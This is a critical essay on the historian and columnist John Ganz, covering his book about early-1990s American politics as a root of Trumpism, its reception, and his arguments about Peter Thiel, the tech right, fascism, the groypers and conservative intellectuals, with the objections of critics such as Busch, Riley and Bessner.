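Ganz answered in *Richard Beck is an Idiot* that the weaknesses of 1992 returned in a more severe form after the 2008 financial crisis and the war on terror, and produced a similar kind of politician. If that is plausible, he argued, he does not have to prove that Trump learned anything from Duke, Buchanan or Perot. This is a reasonable argument that the politicians resemble each other because similar conditions produced them. But it depends heavily on what happened between 1993 and 2016, which *When the Clock Broke* leaves out.

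Ganz also listed direct connections. Trump told the television host Larry King in late 1991 that Duke and Buchanan were using anger effectively. Trump began his political career in Perot's Reform Party and has acknowledged Buchanan as a precursor. Duke endorsed him in 2016, and many Republican staff members now read Francis and Rothbard. The King interview is especially useful because it shows that Trump was interested in this politics at the time, but Ganz missed it while researching the book. The staff members' reading is evidence that Francis's ideas still influence some Republicans, but it cannot explain why Trump won, since they may have started reading Francis afterwards because he seemed to have predicted the victory.

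Busch makes the most careful case against treating Trump as a descendant of these earlier figures in the Claremont Review of Books. He accepts that the outlines of Trumpism appeared in the early 1990s, but says the line from there to Trump is "anything but straight". Trump courted and won growing numbers of non-white voters, as Duke never could. Trump also did not share Buchanan's hostility to homosexuality or Perot's horror of deficits. Busch concludes that the earlier outsiders offered several versions of a theme from which Trump could choose.

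This is closer to Ganz's position than Busch allows. Ganz wrote in the introduction that Trump "represented the crystallization of elements" still unformed in the early 1990s. Oliver Traldi, writing in American Affairs, took this to mean that Trump had made the earlier ideas clearer. Ganz explained in *Another Gripe* that he meant separate materials combining into a fixed shape, as in chemistry. Elsewhere he named the materials as Buchanan's bluster, Perot's folksy promise to fix things, Gotti's gangster charisma and the entertainment value of a radio shock jock. Busch is still right that Ganz never shows them combining.

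Tristan Hughes went further in Jacobin's *The Remaking of the American Right* (2024), arguing that Buchanan stood for a segregationist white supremacy that had already failed, whereas Trump's coalition is more flexible and mainstream. Ganz replied that Buchanan never campaigned for segregation and did notably well in the North. He also doubted that a challenger who helps defeat a sitting president has simply failed. Ganz is right about that, although Buchanan's role in Bush's defeat is hard to separate from Perot's and the recession's.

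### Was the economy to blame?

Reason's reviewer thinks culture and resentment moved Trump's voters more than money did, and that the economic story is far too gloomy. Between 1992 and 2016, he writes, output per person and median personal income more than doubled, and the median hourly wage nearly doubled. These figures are evidently not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over the same years, which wipes out most of the gain in wages. Busch argues more convincingly that the recession of the early 1990s was short and fairly mild, and that a long recovery followed.

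Ganz did allow for the recovery in his introduction, where he wrote that chronic troubles had briefly become acute and then "appeared to go into remission or repose". That fits Busch's facts, but it makes the theory hard to test because it can explain good years as well as bad ones. Ganz needs independent evidence that the troubles persisted through the boom, and the book ends too early to provide it.

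Reason's reviewer also finds nothing special about the 1990s, since Perlstein's account of the 1970s had already described the same resentments. Ganz does look further back, to Joseph McCarthy and the segregationist George Wallace, among others. He can fairly answer that the 1990s were different because the end of the Cold War removed the enemy that had held the right together.

Timms and Beck objected from the left that Ganz says too little about the Democrats who carried on Reagan's policies. Ganz pointed to a passage in his introduction that blames Clinton's administration for doing so. He has since told Robinson that he would make a new version "a little bit more materialist", drawing on the historian Robert Brenner's work on the stagnation of American capitalism.

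The reviewer in Sublation Magazine's *John Ganz Shares the MAGA Idea of the Left* doubted that the book had a thesis and asked what idea of progress had supposedly broken in 1992. Ganz does state a thesis in his introduction, where he says that what broke was public faith in the system Reagan left behind. The reviewer also thought that any link between Trump and the older radical right already seemed dated by June 2024. That criticism has since become less convincing. In a 2025 London Review of Books passage that appears in Bunk's *Repeal the 20th Century*, William Davies argued that Trump's second administration had destroyed the illusion that his movement had no ideas behind it.

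### Nicole Hemmer's 1990s

The historian Nicole Hemmer had covered some of the same history two years earlier in *Partisans* (Basic Books, 2022). She asks why conservatives abandoned Reagan's sunny manner so soon after it had won them two landslides. Part of her answer is that Reagan had always been more cheerful than his movement, and that the end of the Cold War removed a source of discipline. She also shows how cable television and talk radio rewarded outrage, and how Republicans turned to winning Congress by stirring up their most committed voters.

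In *Can the Origins of Today's Right Be Traced to the 1990s?*, Ganz (2022) called this very persuasive but wanted more about the country outside the conservative movement. He asked why so many other Americans shared the movement's bitter mood. *When the Clock Broke* is in large part his attempt to answer that question.

Hemmer covers some of what Ganz leaves out. She writes about Helen Chenoweth, an Idaho Republican with close ties to the militia movement that Ruby Ridge had inflamed. Chenoweth entered Congress after the 1994 election and asked about "black helicopters" in committee. Her career shows how the Weavers' milieu came to be represented in the Republican Party, a step missing from Ganz's chapter. Dominic Kelly, reviewing *Partisans* for Australian Book Review, notes that Hemmer denies having written a prehistory of Trumpism. But because she follows the party through the decade,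 she gives a fuller account than Ganz of how the fringe moved into it.

### Sales, praise and labels

*When the Clock Broke* was published on June 18, 2024, according to NetGalley (2024). Ten days later, in *John Ganz on how 1992 broke American politics for good*, the journalist David Weigel (2024) called it a New York Times bestseller. According to the bookseller Tattered Cover's *When the Clock Broke* page, it was longlisted for the National Book Critics Circle Award and was one of the Washington Post's ten best books of 2024. Barack Obama put it on his summer reading list. Penguin published a British paperback in June 2025. The American subtitle ends with "How America Cracked Up in the Early 1990s", and the British one with the blunter "the Origins of Trumpism". The American paperback was on sale by September, when Ganz (2025) advertised it to his subscribers in *Good Takes on Bad Discourse;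 Hindsight on 2020; The Age of Innocence*.

Most reviews were favourable, and not only on the left. Jennifer Szalai called the book "unflaggingly entertaining" in The New York Times. Quillette's *Populists Before Trump* (2024) is a warm review by a former Cato research fellow who had been active in the Libertarian Party at the time. The Washington Examiner's Robertson thought it easily the most enlightening of the many books that promise to explain Trump.

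Davies's essay, much of which the economist Brad DeLong (2026) reprints in *(PARTIAL-)CROSSPOST*, credits Ganz with finding a rupture in years that scholars seldom count as a crisis. Davies adds a parallel with Britain, where the years between Margaret Thatcher's fall and New Labour also shaped later politics. DeLong accepts the timing but questions the mechanism. He sides with a reader who wrote to the London Review that the right had held the same views all along but preferred not to voice them during the Cold War, and so had not lost its mind in the 1990s.

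Reviewers disagreed about what to call Ganz. The Claremont Review of Books called him a "freelance journalist", Reason a "progressive essayist", Jacobin an "intellectual historian" and Sublation an "amateur scholar". Klion called him "a historian outside the academy". Ganz calls himself a historian, and objected only when Timms described him as self-taught. He wrote that he has no advanced degree in history but does have a bachelor's degree in it from Michigan, with an honours thesis.

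## What does he say about the American right today, and who disagrees?

Ganz thinks the early-1990s politics he wrote about has since gained rich backers, the presidency and a following among young Republican officials. He calls much of it fascist, and most of the disagreement with him stems from that label.

### Peter Thiel and the tech right

In July 2022, Ganz wrote about Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance software company Palantir. Thiel is the best-known member of the tech right, the technology investors and executives who back right-wing politics. He was then supporting the Senate campaigns of Blake Masters and JD Vance, and journalists were puzzled that a libertarian would fund candidates who wanted a powerful state. In Unpopular Front's *The Enigma of Peter Thiel*, Ganz argued that this was not puzzling, because Thiel was a fascist.

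Ganz's first premise is that Thiel believes in an elite entitled to rule. Thiel wrote for the Cato Institute in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and that the growth of welfare and votes for women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. Ganz takes "freedom" here to mean freedom for entrepreneurs, which voters will restrict if they get the chance. His second premise, for which he relies on Max Chafkin's biography *The Contrarian*, is that Thiel joins technological progress to national restoration. The third is that Thiel looks to a populist leader to bring this about. Ganz sees this as a version of Rothbard's old plan to have such a leader smash what was left of the New Deal.

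Ganz adds that Thiel wants a security state with few legal limits, and that Thiel has suggested America rely on Echelon, a secret intelligence network, instead of the United Nations. He also describes Thiel's associates, above all the blogger Curtis Yarvin. After the 2020 election, Yarvin proposed that Republican state legislatures reverse Trump's defeat and that Trump then claim emergency powers and ignore Congress and the courts. Ganz concluded that Thiel was probably more clearly fascist than any other prominent figure in the country, including Trump.

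Libertarians, however, distrust the state that fascists glorified. Ganz replied that Italian fascism was never a coherent doctrine. He borrowed the phrase "hyphenated fascism" from the historian Alexander De Grand, who used it for the nationalists, Catholics, technocrats and conservatives who joined Mussolini hoping to carry out their own programmes. They shared little beyond common enemies and a promise of national greatness. Many industrialists would have preferred free markets but accepted the regime for labour peace and military contracts. Even Ludwig von Mises, the economist whose ideas Rothbard developed, wrote in 1927 that fascism had saved European civilisation for the moment, though he called it an "emergency makeshift" and warned against seeing it as anything more.

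This explains how a man with libertarian ideas could belong to a fascist coalition, but it doesn't help readers tell a fascist from any other rich man who dislikes democracy. Some of the evidence is also thin. Ganz traces Thiel's outlook partly to a childhood in Namibia, where Thiel's father supervised engineers at a uranium mine run on apartheid lines, and partly to Thiel's fondness for Mordor, the evil realm in Tolkien's novels. Thiel's own published remarks about democracy are much better evidence than either.

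A reader of Unpopular Front warned Ganz not to take Thiel's ideas too literally because venture capitalists deal in "buzz and hype". But Thiel's spending on candidates suggests he means at least some of what he says.

By 2025 the tech right extended well beyond Thiel, and Ganz wrote about it in his column for The Nation. In February he argued that the tech oligarchs wanted a docile public and the appearance of public acclaim for a deeply elitist vision. In June he argued that "reactionary modernism" explained Silicon Valley's attraction to Trump. The historian Jeffrey Herf had used the term for German nationalists who embraced modern technology and rejected liberal democracy. Ganz's argument is close to the second premise of the Thiel essay, but it applies to an industry.

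### Girard and Schmitt

Ganz has also tried to explain Thiel through the ideas of the French thinker René Girard, whom he discussed with Sitman and Adler-Bell on an episode of Know Your Enemy. Girard taught at Stanford, where Thiel belonged to his small reading group in the 1990s. He argued that people learn what to want by imitating one another, that this makes them rivals, and that communities have traditionally restored peace by turning together on an innocent scapegoat.

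Paul Leslie was in the same group. In *From Philosophy to Power*, an essay for the magazine Salmagundi, he calls the podcast discussion informed and thoughtful, but he is not convinced by the speakers' suggestion that Girard's ideas caused Thiel's right-wing politics. He points to another mentor, the Stanford minister Robert Hamerton-Kelly, who organised the group and thought human violence was practically automatic. Girard was more open to the possibility that people could imitate each other peacefully.

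This is a good defence of Girard, but a weaker objection to Ganz's view of Thiel. Leslie writes that Girard's work was "instrumental in shaping" Thiel's worldview, and that Thiel distorted it. He also describes a 2004 paper, "The Straussian Moment", in which Thiel argued that liberal tolerance had left the West unable to face enemies such as the September 11 attackers. Thiel's paper drew on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Six months before his essay on Thiel, Ganz (2022) had placed Schmitt among the reactionary and "proto-fascist" thinkers of Weimar Germany in *Reading, Watching 01.20*. The remark about Echelon that Ganz quotes also comes from the 2004 paper. Leslie and Ganz therefore largely agree that Thiel is impatient with constitutional limits.

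### Calling Trump a fascist

In *The Battle Over Civil Society*, Ganz described himself as a "fervent partisan" of the view that Trumpism is a variant of fascism. He identifies fascism less by its doctrines than by who takes part and what they attempt. In *Conjunctive History & the Fascism Question*, Baumann (2026) gives a definition that he says he shares with Ganz, in which a charismatic leader gains the support of elites who have lost power, attempts a coup from above, and claims to be restoring an imagined people. Trump's effort to stay in office after losing the 2020 election matters a great deal under this definition.

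In September 2025, Ganz asked in *Trump's Petty-Tyrant Brand of Fascism* (2025) whether the second Trump administration could meaningfully be called a fascist regime. He pointed to masked federal police at an opposition politician's rally and to what he considered martial law in Washington. CounterPunch's *Fascism and Liberal Complicity* (2025) quotes his remark in the column that the regime is so "cheap and tawdry" that the word "fascism" would give it a dignity it does not deserve. It concludes that Ganz had rejected the label. This is probably a misreading, since the headline calls petty tyranny a brand of fascism and Ganz was still defending the term a year later. But the remark does show that he is uneasy with the word's grandeur.

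Ganz has a better answer to people who find Trump too ridiculous to be a fascist. According to Bunk's *American Fascism*, he often names the interwar fascist parties that never took power, as a reminder that Hitler's followers would have looked just as absurd if they had failed. "Everything kind of looks farcical until it doesn't," he says. This answers the objection but doesn't prove that Trump is a fascist, because many politicians are absurd without being fascists.

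Scholars are also divided over the word "fascism". *Lacerations, or Taking the Continuing Fascism Debate with a Grain of Salt* (2026) groups Ganz with Jason Stanley, Timothy Snyder and Ruth Ben-Ghiat, and notes that Paxton came to think the word potentially useful after January 6. It lists Stanley Payne and Roger Griffin, both leading historians of fascism, among those who still reject the word for the Trump administration.

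The sociologist Dylan Riley gave Ganz some of the most specific reasons for doubt in their conversation about civil society. Riley argued that fascist parties grew where people already belonged to many clubs and associations. These parties had members, secretaries and local branches, and copied the socialist parties they fought in the streets. Riley saw nothing like this in Trump's first term. He added that fascism arose in second-rank powers trying to overturn a world order led by Britain, whereas Trump's foreign policy was "erratic and timid".

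Ganz thinks Riley's work, read differently, supports his own side. Riley also argues that fascists exploited a crisis in which people no longer felt represented by parliaments and parties and wanted something more direct. That crisis resembles the loss of faith Ganz describes in 1990s America. But the resemblance doesn't answer Riley's point about organisation, and Ganz's usual reply, that social media can now gather a crowd without an organisation, answers only part of it. Riley's remark about timidity looks weaker now. Trump went to war with Iran in February 2026 even though many of his closest advisers were opposed, according to the leading account cited in New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump*.

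### The debate with Daniel Bessner

Ganz's most persistent opponent on the subject is Daniel Bessner, a historian at the University of Washington. The two debated it live on November 25, 2026, and Ganz, Bessner and Sussman (2026) released the recording in *Mutual Ruin* the next day. Baumann's account of the debate is openly hostile to Bessner but sets out several of his arguments.

Bessner sharply distinguished historical reasoning from reasoning by analogy. He would rather explain Trump through American history, which has many harsh immigration policies of its own, than through comparisons with Mussolini, and he thinks Trump fits fairly well with Reaganism. He also emphasized that Trump left office after the 2020 election. Ganz replied that Trump had tried to stay, and asked whether Reagan had ever tried to overthrow liberal democracy.

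Baumann objects that an American fascist would naturally use American tools, so precedents for the immigration raids cannot show that Trump is not a fascist. That is right, but it also makes the raids alone weak evidence that he is one.

Bessner's most important claim was that fascism means a transformation of society. Even if a large part of Trump's movement called itself neo-Nazi, he said, that would be immaterial. Baumann asks whether Hitler would not have been a fascist if somebody had assassinated him in 1931. The example works well against Bessner's definition when the subject is a movement or its leader, but less well when it is a regime, as in Ganz's September 2025 column, because it is then reasonable to ask how far the government has changed the country.

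Bessner also has a political objection. Reason's *The F-Word and Its Consequences*, a review of an essay collection, summarises a piece he wrote with the philosopher Ben Burgis. Contributors to the book warn that talk of fascism hides the causes of right-wing populism, such as the Iraq War and the Great Recession, and restores the reputations of the politicians responsible. They call this "Trump washing". The charge may fit some of Trump's critics, but it does not fit Ganz, who blames the Reagan economy, the 2008 crisis and the war on terror.

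In a postscript to the recording, Ganz regretted not mentioning that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson used Ernst Fraenkel's term "dual state" in her dissent in *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about judges' power to block presidential orders nationwide. Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, argued that Nazi Germany had two systems of government side by side. In one, courts went on enforcing contracts and property rights much as before. In the other, officials could do whatever they liked to people they considered enemies, and these officials also decided which system applied to whom.

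The idea explains how a dictatorship can seem normal to most people living under it, so the fact that ordinary life continues in America does not prove Ganz wrong. It is less useful for deciding whether the government is fascist, because other kinds of dictatorship have also kept the ordinary courts open.

### Groypers and "The Coming Purge"

Ganz's other main claim about the present right is that neo-Nazi propaganda, memes and people are steadily moving into the Republican Party and the federal government. In Unpopular Front's *The Coming Purge*, he calls this "groyperfication", after the groypers, who follow Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist livestreamer who denies the Holocaust. The groypers are named after the cartoon toad many of them have used as an online avatar, and Unpopular Front treats them as the successors of the alt-right.

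Ganz wrote the post in October 2025, after Politico reported on racist group chats among Young Republicans and a swastika in a Republican congressional office. He also cited material posted by official government accounts, and Fuentes's boast that there were groypers "in every department". Fuentes had reason to exaggerate, but Ganz thought the claim was probably true.

Several writers on the right soon described the same trend. Hanania (2025) wrote two weeks later that the "total Groyperification" of the party was nearly complete, after the president of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, defended Tucker Carlson for interviewing Fuentes. Rod Dreher reported in The Free Press that a Washington insider estimated that "30 to 40 percent" of young Republican staff were Fuentes sympathisers. A conservative columnist, in the Washington Examiner's *The kids are alt-right*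 (2026), called this a friend's guess and thought the true figure was lower, but still found the direction alarming. Ganz's claim that the groypers are gaining ground is therefore well supported, though nobody has reliable numbers.

He thinks the return of antisemitism is connected to Trump's kind of politics. After discussing groyperfication on The Ezra Klein Show, he wrote on Unpopular Front that political antisemitism always belongs to a movement that attacks liberal democracy and wants a strongman to speak for the "real" people. "Always" is too strong, since tsarist officials used antisemitism to defend an autocracy that already existed. His argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why "America First" politics keeps attracting antisemites.

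Ganz's proposal for dealing with the groypers is more contentious. Ganz (2025) subtitled the post "We're going to need a left-wing Joe McCarthy" and wrote that if the Democrats regained power they would "have to do a bit of purging". He had once criticized Rothbard for admiring McCarthy's methods. The tone is partly joking, but the proposal seems serious, and he does not say who should lose their jobs or how anyone would establish what they believe.

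Ganz knows that Leo Ribuffo, a historian of the American far right, argued that an exaggerated "Brown Scare" about fascist subversion under Franklin Roosevelt prepared the way for the abuses of the Red Scare. The magazine Reason gives examples, including a covert FBI campaign against the America First Committee, which opposed entering the Second World War. Ganz answers this objection by saying that today's threat is real and massive. Even if it is, a purge could still catch innocent people.

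He also doubts that purging individuals would work. He writes that the movement has no roots to pull up, following Hannah Arendt, who compared evil to a fungus spreading over a surface.

In the post, Ganz attacks both sides of the left. He says some anti-racists failed to distinguish the far right from the centre, while "anti-anti-fascists" denied there was a threat at all. His example is Bessner, who had written that "No self-identified fascist is taken seriously in American society." Fuentes's rise has made that sentence look badly wrong, but it doesn't refute Bessner's separate argument about what fascism is.

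Two months later, Ganz (2025) argued in *How the Groypers Hope to Remake Trump's GOP* that Trump was losing his hold on the party and that Fuentes saw an opening. Ganz ended the column by warning Fuentes that fascist movements combine "populist rowdies" with some of the owning class, who expect to use the rowdies as thugs and may later turn on them. He reminded Fuentes of Ernst Röhm, the leader of Hitler's brownshirts, whom Hitler ordered killed in 1934.

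### What conservative intellectuals do

In September 2026 Ganz wrote about the respectable conservatives who had let this happen. The broadcaster Erick Erickson had just published an exposé of wealthy radicals and groypers on the right. In *Better Late Than Never?*, Ganz (2026) agreed that the two groups could strengthen each other without coordinating, but he objected to Erickson's explanation, which blamed an infection by the ideas of Carl Schmitt and, ultimately, Satan.

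Ganz looked instead at Erickson's own record. Erickson withdrew Trump's invitation to a conservative gathering in 2015 and refused to vote for him in 2016. By 2019 he said Trump had earned his vote, because the policies were worth having. Ganz argues that the right changed through many such choices, made by people who saw what was wrong but decided to keep the coalition together.

This is a better explanation than the one in *The Coming Purge*, where Ganz had called the far right's spread an "infection and infestation". Readers can check the choices of someone like Erickson against the record, but the disease metaphor leaves out the people who made such choices.

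A week later, in *From Shitpost to Bullshit*, Ganz (2026) argued more generally that conservative intellectuals follow their movement rather than lead it. They take what its angriest members already want and make it sound acceptable. He calls them "conjunctural intellectuals", a term from the scholar Robert Carley for people who attach themselves to a movement during a crisis and make careers supplying its slogans and arguments. Gramsci's "organic intellectual", by contrast, comes from the group he speaks for.

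His example was a Republican candidate in Texas, Bo French, who posted a photograph of South Asian students celebrating a football victory and suggested that foreigners were displacing Americans. Some leading Republicans condemned him. Days later, the activist Christopher Rufo and the publisher Jonathan Keeperman discussed "The Indian Question" on their podcast. Ganz says they turned a crude complaint about too many Indians into a conversation about visas, assimilation and national identity. He classes Rufo as conjunctural and Keeperman, a former anonymous troll, as organic.

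The example is good support for the claim that intellectuals launder prejudice, but it weakens the claim that they never set the agenda. Ganz says that Rufo turns cultural quarrels into concepts and then into institutional campaigns, which sounds a lot like leadership. The theory also needs adjusting to fit Francis, who by Ganz's own account imagined Trumpism decades before it had a leader. Ganz could reply that Francis foresaw the movement without directing it. Ganz returned to Know Your Enemy to discuss these pieces, and he posted the episode on October 13 under the title "What Do Conservative Intellectuals Do?" (Ganz, 2026, *Blood and Politics; Reflections on France; Political Judgment*).

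### Did he see it coming?

When Ganz raised his newsletter's price in November 2026, he asked who else had predicted the emergence of the tech right in 2022 and "called the Iran war in November 2024". He said he was "kind of joking" about being years ahead of the big publications, but thought it was "sort of true".

The first claim is about half right. In his July 2022 essay, Ganz identified Thiel's combination of technology, nationalism and contempt for democracy well before most commentators were writing about a tech right. But on whether Thiel could persuade other capitalists to back his next political project, he wrote, "I would say, at this point, probably not." He allowed that an economic crisis, labour unrest and a panic about liberal culture might change that. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk stood together at Trump's inauguration.

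Another post from 2022, which Ganz quotes in *From Shitpost to Bullshit*, came closer. Writing about Twitter under Musk, he described a politics with rich donors at the top and armies of trolls on the public platforms. Between them were think tanks, magazines and podcasts that turned "the coin of mob grievance" into something respectable.

The claim about Iran is unconfirmed. A forecast in November 2024 would have come fifteen months before the war, but Ganz gave no title, link or quotation for it. Without the wording, it is impossible to say whether he predicted a war or only thought one was possible.
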